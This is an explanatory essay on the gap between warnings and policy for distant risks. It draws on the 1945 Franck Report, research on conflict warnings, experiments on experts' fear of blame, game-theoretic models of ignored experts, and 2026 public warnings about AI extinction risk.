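# How advocates for distant technology risks get warnings heard by policymakers

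## What a warning about a distant risk must do to change policy

A distant risk is a possible harm that lies years ahead or has no precedent, so past experience is of little help in judging it. In 1945 a nuclear arms race was such a risk. Today many scientists describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, and some of them think it could cause human extinction. People who see such a danger can rarely prevent it alone. They need a government to pass a law, sign a treaty or pay for a precaution, often before voters have felt any harm. Warners, the people and groups who tell others about a possible harm and urge action, often fail to get any. Scholars of conflict prevention use the term "warning-response gap" for the difference between the warnings people gave and the preventive action governments took.

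### Warnings, forecasts and signs of danger

The National Intelligence University (2024) found little consensus among US intelligence agencies on what a warning is, even after decades of writing on the subject. It also noted that authors use terms such as "strategic" and "tactical" warning in contradictory ways.

Research on war offers a more workable definition of a warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, treat a warning as a variable mix of three claims. The knowledge claim is that harm may be coming, the relevance claim is that the harm matters to the person addressed, and the action claim is that this person should do something in particular about it. Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, a study of German experts before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, requires only a knowledge claim about future harm. People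 who warn about distant risks usually make all three claims, since they want something done.

A forecast is broader than a warning, because it can concern anything, good or bad, and needs no addressee. A hydrologist who estimates next week's river level has made a forecast, and gives a warning when she tells the mayor that the town will flood. A sign of danger is less than either, because it exists whether or not anyone interprets it and tells others. Troops gathering at a border, for example, are a sign from which an informed observer could infer an attack. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that writers on the warning-response gap should separate signs from actual warnings more clearly. The difference affects how much blame a government deserves, because overlooking a sign is a different mistake from failing to act on a warning.

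### The stages

Between the first person who sees a risk and a policy that lasts, a warning has to get through six stages:

1. Someone voices it, instead of keeping quiet or burying it in a routine report.
2. Someone with the power to act, or a close adviser, notices it.
3. That person believes it, which means accepting both the claim and the good faith of the warner.
4. The government ranks it above other business that competes for the same money and attention.
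5. Officials turn it into a measure that can pass, often in the short period after a crisis when new policy becomes possible.
6. Later governments keep the measure, fund it and enforce it.

The stages can occur in a different order, and a government may adopt a useful measure for some unrelated reason, but the stages still help to identify where a warning failed. Meyer and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), where they ask why officials largely accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. In their view, a warning that changed a minister's mind had some effect even if it produced no policy, and a researcher who checks only whether prevention followed will miss that effect.

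### The Franck Report

In 1945 the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build an atomic bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) explains that the main work had by then moved elsewhere, leaving the Chicago scientists more time than their colleagues for second thoughts. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on nuclear policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton brought this news to Chicago, and a group under James Franck soon formed its own committee. They finished their report on June 11.

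Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep itself safe alone. Secrecy would fail because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and Soviet researchers could retrace the American steps within a few years. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, very probably had its own ore. Superior industry would produce more and bigger bombs, but a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. By then, they estimated, an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more. The only protections they could see were an international agreement or the dispersal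 of American cities and factories.

Their advice about Japan followed from this. After a surprise attack, they argued, other nations would hardly trust the United States when it proposed to abolish the weapon. They suggested first exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They left open using it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even if no international agreement was possible, they advised against early use, because rivals would speed up their own work once they knew that the bomb worked, and each year of delay would lengthen the American lead. They conceded that waiting might be unwise if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

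Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of the secretary's assistants. Compton attached a cover note objecting that the group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would not know what to expect in the next one. Accounts differ on whether Stimson saw the report. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it uncertain, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), he responded by asking his Scientific Panel for its view.

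The panel answered the proposal on June 16. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that some fellow scientists wanted a demonstration and feared that military use would spoil later negotiations. They did not dispute the danger of an arms race, and they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", so they favoured direct military use. The Interim Committee agreed on June 21, according to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI).

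The warning therefore stopped at the fourth stage. The scientists had voiced it, and Stimson's advisers had noticed it, though perhaps Stimson himself had not. Officials also accepted much of the factual claim. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee already expected a lead of only three to ten years over the Soviet Union. But its members ranked ending the current war above preventing a future arms race, and they had settled the question ten days before Franck's group finished writing.

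A petition that the physicist Leo Szilard started soon afterwards got less far. It drew 67 signatures at the Oak Ridge site and 69 in Chicago, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The public could not read the report until May 1946, and even then it was censored. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors had removed purely political passages, including one on how an attack on Japan could destroy the chances of an agreement.

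### Unreceptive leaders or poor warnings

The aide's lie and the committee's early decision suggest that the listeners were at fault, but the warning may also have been flawed. Stimson was asking how to end the war. Franck's group doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, but they offered no alternative.

Scholars of the warning-response gap disagree over whether the problem lies with leaders or with the warnings themselves. The conventional explanation is that leaders had good warnings but lacked the will to act. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Christoph Meyer, a professor of international politics, kept encountering the claim that officials had disregarded plentiful, high-quality warnings before a disaster, and wondered whether the warnings had really been so good.

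Meyer and colleagues' *Warning about War* (2019) is the fullest test of that doubt. It examines four conflicts in depth: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It follows warnings to the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The chapter *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) calls this selection a "best-case design" because all six had committed themselves to preventing conflict, so their success rate is probably no guide to governments that have made no such promise. The part on campaigning organisations, *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), draws on interviews with 154 people from NGOs and think tanks and 127 journalists and officials, as well as a text analysis of published warnings and a survey of recipients.

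In their conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), they name six factors that matter most for whether a warning persuades:

- how hard the particular case is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake politically in the country concerned
- the ability and credibility of warners inside government, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts
- how far a small group of highly credible outsiders engages with the case
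- how many other issues compete for attention
- the leanings of existing policy

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) concludes that earlier researchers over-counted warnings. Most of the analysis that reached officials was not labelled as a warning, or it hedged the warning and buried it in ordinary reporting. The paper's main example is Rwanda, since many people regard the 1994 genocide there as the plainest case of leaders who knew and did nothing. It rechecks the sources that other writers cite and finds that most contained no actual warning and gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers claimed.

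King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, which summarises the project behind the book, ranks the relationship between warner and recipient far above the qualities of the message. The most powerful warners were senior diplomats who knew the country and whom recipients saw as one of their own. In the book's success story, Darfur in 2004, the warners were Andrew Natsios, head of the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Sudan. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019), by Meyer and his co-authors, credits their standing, but also their repeated attempts, search for other channels and readiness to risk their careers.

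Leaders also bear some responsibility when warnings fail. Three of the six factors (political stakes, competing issues and existing policy) describe the recipient's situation, which a warner can't change by writing better. Michaels's study of Germany offers stronger evidence that recipients can be at fault. She collected what selected researchers in think tanks and universities published between November 1, 2021 and February 23, 2022, the day before the invasion of Ukraine, and judged their warnings timely, accurate and convincing. Yet the experts she interviewed had found little government interest in discussing such an attack, and officials told her they had expected the high costs to deter Moscow.

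Meyer has since put more emphasis on the receptivity of leaders. In *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, an article in Centrum Balticum's *Baltic Rim Economies 1/2026* (2026), he writes that receptivity matters more than the quality of analysis, though both matter. He points out that foresight may expose weaknesses that leaders feel they lack the money or political capital to fix, and that bureaucracies find ways to keep troublesome analysis from being seen. The essay is short and has no new data, but it concerns long-range foresight, which resembles a warning about a distant risk more closely than an alert about a war some weeks away does. For distant risks, it therefore seems reasonable to give receptivity more weight than the 2019 book did, while keeping the book's finding that many supposed warnings were never clear ones.

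### The selection problem

Books and articles about ignored warnings tend to feature people who turned out to be right, so readers can't learn from them how often a warning deserves action. Suppose governments receive 1,000 warnings of disaster over several decades and 20 come true. A book about those 20 will make it look as if officials should have listened every time. An official weighing a new warning needs to know that 2 percent of all warnings came true, which nobody can work out from the 20 stories. The official also needs to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would entirely prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 1 percent.

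The missing cases are mostly false alarms, meaning warnings, justified or not, about a harm that does not occur. People forget them quickly. Some are mistakes. In others, a government prevented the harm by following the advice, so there is no disaster to investigate.

Careful research has this difficulty too. Meyer, De Franco and Otto's four main cases all ended in violence, so their study can explain why some warnings persuaded more than others but not how often warnings of war prove false. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) guard against hindsight by asking when leaders should have been surprised and trying to separate excusable errors from negligent ones, but their six cases are also all crises that happened. Michaels improved on this by gathering expert statements from a fixed period instead of looking for the ones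 that proved right, but she also chose a crisis that ended in an invasion.

The Franck Report's predictions have a mixed record. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about when Franck and his colleagues had expected rivals to catch up, and the arms race they had warned of followed. But they also thought such a race would probably lead to nuclear war, which has not happened in the eight decades since. Nobody can know whether demonstrating the bomb on a barren island would have produced the agreement they hoped for.

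### Public warnings about AI

The outcome with AI is still open, so nobody can yet say which warnings were right. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people might be unable to interfere in time with a fast machine, so they had better be sure its purpose was the one they wanted. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better ones. He mostly welcomed the prospect, provided humans could keep the machine under control. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to many readers in *Wired* in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In January 2015 AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for research to keep AI beneficial. In March 2023 the same institute asked AI labs to pause training their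 most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

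## Why people who see a risk hesitate to warn

Experts who see a danger often have a personal reason to keep quiet. If they warn about an unlikely risk, probably nothing will happen, and others may then blame them for the scare and the wasted money.

### Why a sound warning usually looks wrong

Suppose a virologist sees a 5 percent chance that a dangerous new virus will emerge within three years, and she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time. Her warning will still look wrong in 19 cases out of 20. If ten equally well-calibrated experts warn about ten independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. There is therefore about a 60 percent chance that all ten experts will look foolish, although none of them made a mistake.

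Even an unlikely risk may be well worth warning about, because a precaution can still pay for itself. For an outbreak with a 5 percent chance of happening, a $10 billion vaccine programme is worth buying if it would prevent more than $200 billion of harm in that outbreak.

A warning benefits society, but the expert who gives it bears any embarrassment. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines this problem for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A physicist who speaks out becomes a laughingstock if nothing happens. If the disaster happens, nobody survives to credit the physicist or blame a colleague who kept quiet. And if the objection stops the experiment, nobody will learn whether it was right. This is an inference from incentives, but it fits any extinction risk, since nobody who warns of one can get credit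 afterwards.

Experts may hold back even when their audience is perfectly rational. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who wants only to seem well informed and whose message the listener cannot check on receipt. In their simplest case there are two possible outcomes, and the expert receives a private signal about which one is coming. Suppose the signal is right 80 percent of the time and everyone starts out giving disaster a 5 percent chance. An alarming signal raises that chance to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The expert still has about an 83 percent chance of being right by announcing that all is well, and so has a reason to hide the signal. With a signal of this quality, the expert will report honestly only if the starting probability is between 20 and 80 percent, which excludes most distant risks.

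In several more complex versions of the model, experts still lean towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme prediction makes them look badly informed. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that concern for reputation may lead experts who know their own ability to exaggerate, if the audience expects them to report their full belief.

### Outcome bias

Real audiences are less fair than the one in the model. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 percent of patients. The operation succeeds in one version and the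 man dies in the other, but the physician has the same information in both. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The sample of twenty students was very small, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The bias appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

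Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision can reasonably learn something from its outcome if they don't know what the decision-maker knew, which is why they told their students the odds. Officials usually don't know what the experts who warn them know, so a false alarm should lower their opinion of the warner a little. Suppose half of all warners are careful and half are alarmists, and that 5 percent of the dangers the careful ones warn about occur, compared with 0.1 percent for the alarmists. One false alarm should reduce an official's confidence that a particular warner is careful from 50 percent to 49 percent, and twenty in a row should reduce it only to 27 percent.

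### Experiments on the reluctance to warn

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people foresee this blame and hold back because of it. Its ten studies had 5,342 participants in total. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine. Half would have to warn under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. The public group's average willingness was still above the midpoint of the scale, so fear of blame reduced willingness to warn but did not eliminate it.

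The next study compared unlikely risks with likely ones. Some of its 539 American participants imagined a storm with a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, while others imagined one with a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same. Participants who imagined the unlikely storm feared more blame and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 versus 3.24). In both cases, a sample of 381 people in China was more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity.

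Caviola and colleagues also asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue, either a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. The officials favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Another study asked 500 AI researchers to consider warning about two dangers from advanced AI, and to treat both as equally important to prepare for. These researchers worried more about criticism for warning about the unlikely, severe danger than about the likely, smaller one (3.56 against 2.96).

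Such fears appear realistic. In one study, judges and lawyers, who assess other people's decisions for a living, considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the risk had not materialized.

The most useful finding for campaigners is that people were much readier to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, since they would not have to take the blame alone. This could silence a whole field. Suppose there are ten experts, and the first will speak regardless, the second once one other person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up warning. Without the first, nobody does, although the other nine are just as worried. Caviola and colleagues found a similar cascade in a simulation, in which the experts who thought the risk most likely spoke first and made it easier for the rest. This order also creates a problem for listeners, because the earliest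 estimates to reach the public will tend to be the highest.

All of this evidence concerns imagined situations, and most of the differences are modest. Some experts may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* identified four ways that specialists saw their role in policy on electromagnetic fields, such as those from power lines and phones. Only one, which 13 experts shared, was the "early warner" who wanted further precautions. Experts in the other three roles did not share the early warners' objections to current policy.

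Experts can also be blamed for staying silent. After an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted a group of seismologists of manslaughter for failing to warn (Rostami-Tabar, 2024). An appeal court later acquitted them. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), on scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites research suggesting that national governments tend to shift blame onto experts and citizens in long crises. But experts risk this kind of blame only if the disaster happens, and an unlikely disaster probably won't. The blame also falls mainly on people with an official duty to advise, so an outside researcher has much less to fear from saying nothing.

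### Do false alarms destroy trust?

People who see a risk also worry that if they raise one false alarm, they won't be believed when they warn of the next danger. Most of the evidence on how false alarms affect credibility comes from weather and other natural hazards, where alarms are frequent enough to study.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington. They had 354 psychology students act as a company that salts icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent, and even excellent advice would often lead to salting on a night that stayed above freezing. When 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms instead of 64 percent,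 the students trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Telling students the probability of frost improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

Studies outside the laboratory conflict on the effects of false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) reports 2009 research that linked high regional rates of false tornado alarms to more deaths and injuries. A 2015 literature review found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods showed no such effect. In a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, respondents were very bad at estimating how often alarms were false, and residents of places with many false alarms were still among the most likely to take shelter. According to *Can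 unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that false collision alarms reduced drivers' compliance, while others found little difference.

Failing to warn of a disaster also damages trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment, led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden, in which people spent points on protection over ten seasons. They spent less when forecasts gave many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. They spent more when forecasts often missed extreme seasons, because they stopped believing the reassuring ones. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed, whereas failures to warn at the volcanoes Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting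 criticism.

However, people do not always weigh false alarms against misses sensibly in advance. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured what people would pay for warning signals of different quality in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, and concluded that their subjects probably used a rule of thumb that treated the two errors alike.

The evidence gives experts little reason to think that a single honest false alarm will ruin them, but it is weaker for distant risks than for storms. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who worked on the 2019 survey, told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to tornadoes may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, a faulty siren went off eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody was following.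 But those alarms were malfunctions, so residents could not learn from them how likely the dam was to fail.

### Ways to make warning easier

Telling people to disregard the outcome probably won't solve the problem. *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (Conklin, 2022) quotes a 2002 finding that the search for effective remedies had been "largely unsuccessful". Changing how experts give warnings looks more promising.

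The easiest change is to state a probability. In one of Caviola and colleagues' studies, when a danger never arrived, people found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had said how likely it was. LeClerc and Joslyn's result supports this, and *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions of an eruption. But numbers can also backfire. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how physicists learned to keep them out of the debate about the Large Hadron Collider. If a safety study shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a billion, the public may mistake that upper limit for the actual estimate. When the possible loss is the whole planet, any number can make the experiment seem not worth the risk. This problem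 mostly affects experts who want to reassure people. Someone who wants to warn about a 5 percent risk seems clearly better off stating the number.

Joint letters address the first-warner problem because everyone goes public at once and no single signatory carries the blame. That may be part of why so many AI researchers signed the open letters of 2015 and 2023. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning from an AI company in order to speak, so it may persuade less. A letter also has to use words that all its signatories accept. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave neither a probability nor a date, so readers could not tell a signatory who feared a 1 percent chance of extinction from one who feared 50 percent. Signatures also don't guarantee that the intended recipient will read a letter, as Szilard found with his petition to Truman.

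Caviola and colleagues propose an anonymous channel that would publish experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but not their names. The virus study only partly supports this idea, because both groups were assured that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, which left the main drawback of anonymity untested. If officials listen most to people they know, as Meyer's research on conflict warnings suggests, an anonymous channel would probably produce more warnings, each with less influence. In a small field, colleagues might also guess who wrote a warning.

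Institutions could instead regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, with a probability and a recommendation for each. An expert who answers a routine question is doing her job and is harder to accuse of alarmism. Laws that require risk assessments rest partly on the same idea. However, a yearly list of forty worries could bury important warnings, just as Meyer and his colleagues found many conflict warnings buried in ordinary reporting. Requiring someone to reply to the most serious items would help.

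### Scoring warners on their record

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks the shame attached to false alarms is a mistake. She points out that the boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people now say that anyone who openly worried about something that turned out fine was crying wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. She accepts that alarmists should not get unlimited excuses. She proposes collecting the predictions of people and movements and scoring them properly, instead of denouncing them each time a danger fails to arrive.

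Scoring forecasts rewards honest warnings, but it barely separates a careful warner from a complacent one when the event is rare. The commonly used Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81. Over many forecasts, people do best by stating what they believe. But if the true chance is 5 percent, always saying 5 percent gives an average score of 0.0475, while always saying zero gives 0.05. Officials would need a very long record to notice that difference, and they could never have such a record for human extinction.

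A shepherd may stand to lose a hundred times as much from a wolf attack as from a false alarm, which makes it reasonable to accept 99 false alarms for every real one. The neighbours who come running may stand to lose only ten times as much from an attack as from a false alarm, so they will reasonably stop responding sooner.

Nobody can score a vague warning for accuracy. "Advanced AI could be catastrophic" has no date or probability, and no event short of the catastrophe would settle it. If scoring became common, people who cared about their reputations might avoid making precise claims. Listeners can discourage this by giving vague warnings no credit when something bad happens, and by asking for dated predictions about the steps that would come before the harm. The Franck Report's estimate of how soon rivals would catch up was such a prediction, and an official could have checked it in 1949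 without waiting for a nuclear war.

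## When a sincere warning is not believed

An expert who overcomes her fear of blame may still change nothing, even if her listeners think she is competent and means well. The economist Philippe Colo has shown how this can happen when the expert cares about everyone but each listener cares only about himself.

### A model of the ignored expert

Colo (2021), in *Cassandra’s Curse*, treats a warning about climate change as cheap talk, which in game theory means a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check. In the model, N actors, who could be people, companies or countries, each decide how much greenhouse gas to emit. Emitting benefits the emitter, but the damage falls on everyone. Actor i, who emits eᵢ, receives

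uᵢ = eᵢ − (ω/β) × (e₁^β + e₂^β + … + e_N^β)

Here ω is the severity of the harm, and β, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the damage rises as emissions grow. The actors know only that ω lies between a and b, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the true value and wants the group as a whole to do as well as possible.

An actor who knew ω would keep emitting until the harm to himself from one more unit equalled the benefit, at eᵢ = (1/ω)^(1/(β−1)). The expert counts the harm to all N actors, so she wants each of them to stop at (1/(Nω))^(1/(β−1)). If β is 2, these amounts are 1/ω and 1/(Nω), so five well-informed actors would each emit five times as much as she would like. To get the result she wants, she would have to convince them that the harm is five times worse than it is, and because they know this, they expect her to exaggerate.

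Colo proves that no message can change the actors' beliefs if

N ≥ ½(1 + b/a)

Suppose the lowest possible harm, a, is 1 and the highest, b, is 9. The threshold is then ½(1 + 9), or five actors. Without advice, the five expect a harm of 5, the midpoint, and with β at 2 they emit 1/5 each. If the true harm is 1, the expert's ideal is also 1/5, so she has no reason to correct their overestimate. If the harm is any worse, she wants them more alarmed than they are. If they believed alarming messages, she would send one even when the harm was milder than the message implied, so they ignore her.

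The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the expert calls the harm "mild" below some cut-off ω₀ and "severe" above it. Actors who hear "severe" expect a harm of (ω₀ + b)/2, but at the cut-off she wants them to act as if it were Nω₀. If Nω₀ is larger, she will prefer to say "severe" even slightly below the cut-off, so the scheme can work only if ω₀ is at most b/(2N − 1). Once N reaches Colo's threshold, that limit is no higher than a, which leaves no possible cut-off between a and b. The scheme can also fail with smaller groups, and two actors are enough for it to fail when damage rises fairly slowly, with β at 2 or less.

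Ignoring the expert can leave the actors much worse off. If the harm in the example is 9, each actor emits 1/5 and ends up with a payoff of −0.7. Had they believed her, each would have emitted 1/9 and ended up with about −0.17. But the group sometimes does better uninformed. If the harm is 1 and the actors learn this, each emits 1 instead of 1/5, and their payoffs fall from 0.1 to −1.5. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026), the newest version of the work, also finds cases in which credible information leaves the group worse off.

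Colo and Pommey also extend the result to many other kinds of prior belief. Communication fails whenever the harm actors expect beforehand is no more than N times the lowest harm they consider possible. In the example, both numbers are 5.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that warnings about distant risks are easier to communicate when a is close to zero. If a falls to 0.01 while b stays at 9, the threshold rises from five actors to 451. (Colo's 2021 draft says communication is harder in this case, which contradicts its own formula.) Someone who could honestly have given reassuring news is easier to believe when they give bad news. Colo and Pommey therefore advise experts to acknowledge how uncertain they are. By this reasoning, AI is a more hopeful case than climate change, since estimates of the danger range from negligible to extinction and a few companies and governments make the main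 decisions.

### What the model leaves out

The expert in Colo and Pommey's model can offer only her word. Real experts can often show evidence that listeners can check, such as a measurement or a failed test. They can also make sacrifices that an insincere person would avoid, and build a reputation over many years. Colo and Pommey accept that these help, and present their model as an extreme case. They think it may fit the late 1980s, when the public had heard that scientists expected global warming but could not yet see its effects.

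The model also has no government that can bind everyone, so each actor hears the warning and decides alone. A parliament that could limit all N actors and cared about all of them would share the expert's aims, and she would have no reason to exaggerate. The model therefore fits a public campaign or rival states better than it fits a scientist briefing a minister about a national danger. For worldwide risks, Colo and Pommey suggest reducing N by combining countries into a few groups whose members share costs.

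Their other suggestions concern who gives the warning. An expert who speaks for the people most exposed to the harm is easier to believe than one who weighs everyone equally, because her aims are closer to those of the actors with the most to lose. Having several experts may also help, but theoretical results are mixed. In some models, competing experts who speak at the same time reveal everything they know, while in others, experts who speak in turn reveal only part of it. A scientific body that issues a single joint view gives up any benefit of this competition.

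Some evidence supports the model's central assumption. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by Lupia in which perceived shared interests and perceived expertise were enough to predict whom people believed, and party loyalty explained nothing more. Nobody seems to have tested the model's most distinctive prediction, that people trust equally good experts less when more actors contribute to the problem.

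### Resigning as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because an insincere person would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt.

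Coxon supported that denial by giving up money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. He therefore left with none, and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but they had worked for years, and Mills presumes they kept their shares.

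Suppose an official thinks a warner is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention. Suppose 10 percent of sincere warners would give up their shares, but only 1 percent of attention-seekers would. A resignation like Coxon's should then raise her confidence that the warner is sincere from 50 percent to about 91 percent. It should raise her belief in the danger by much less, because sincere people can be wrong.

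Coxon's signal also had weaknesses. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had not given up every financial interest in the industry. He gained a very large audience, which an attention-seeker might value more than shares. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that companies under pressure to race would do so later. His resignation was good evidence that he believed this, but it gave officials no new fact to check.

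Dozens of members of Congress called for action after Coxon's posts, but one senior Democrat was unmoved. The lawmaker, who spoke anonymously to Solender (2026) for *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the person making them. Some listeners seem to judge the warner by the claim, so a personal sacrifice does little to persuade them.

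### The charge that AI companies warn for profit

When AI companies warn about their own products, listeners may suspect that the companies hope to gain from it. Some sceptics think that talk of extinction makes the products seem more powerful than they are. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the companies use such talk to avoid regulation. In December 1953, executives of American cigarette companies decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives are doing something new by stressing future catastrophes so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and so that only the companies seem able to control what they have built.

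Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, several executives joined the call to pause training powerful systems, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, according to him, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

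These events fit Kayser-Bril's theory, but they also fit a simpler one. A company that truly feared the technology might keep building it because it expected its rivals to continue. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message worked. The fear is also older than the industry. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about losing control of machines in the 1960s, when no company could gain from it.

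Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon's posts, but Anthropic staff said that the fear was real. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" wrote Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

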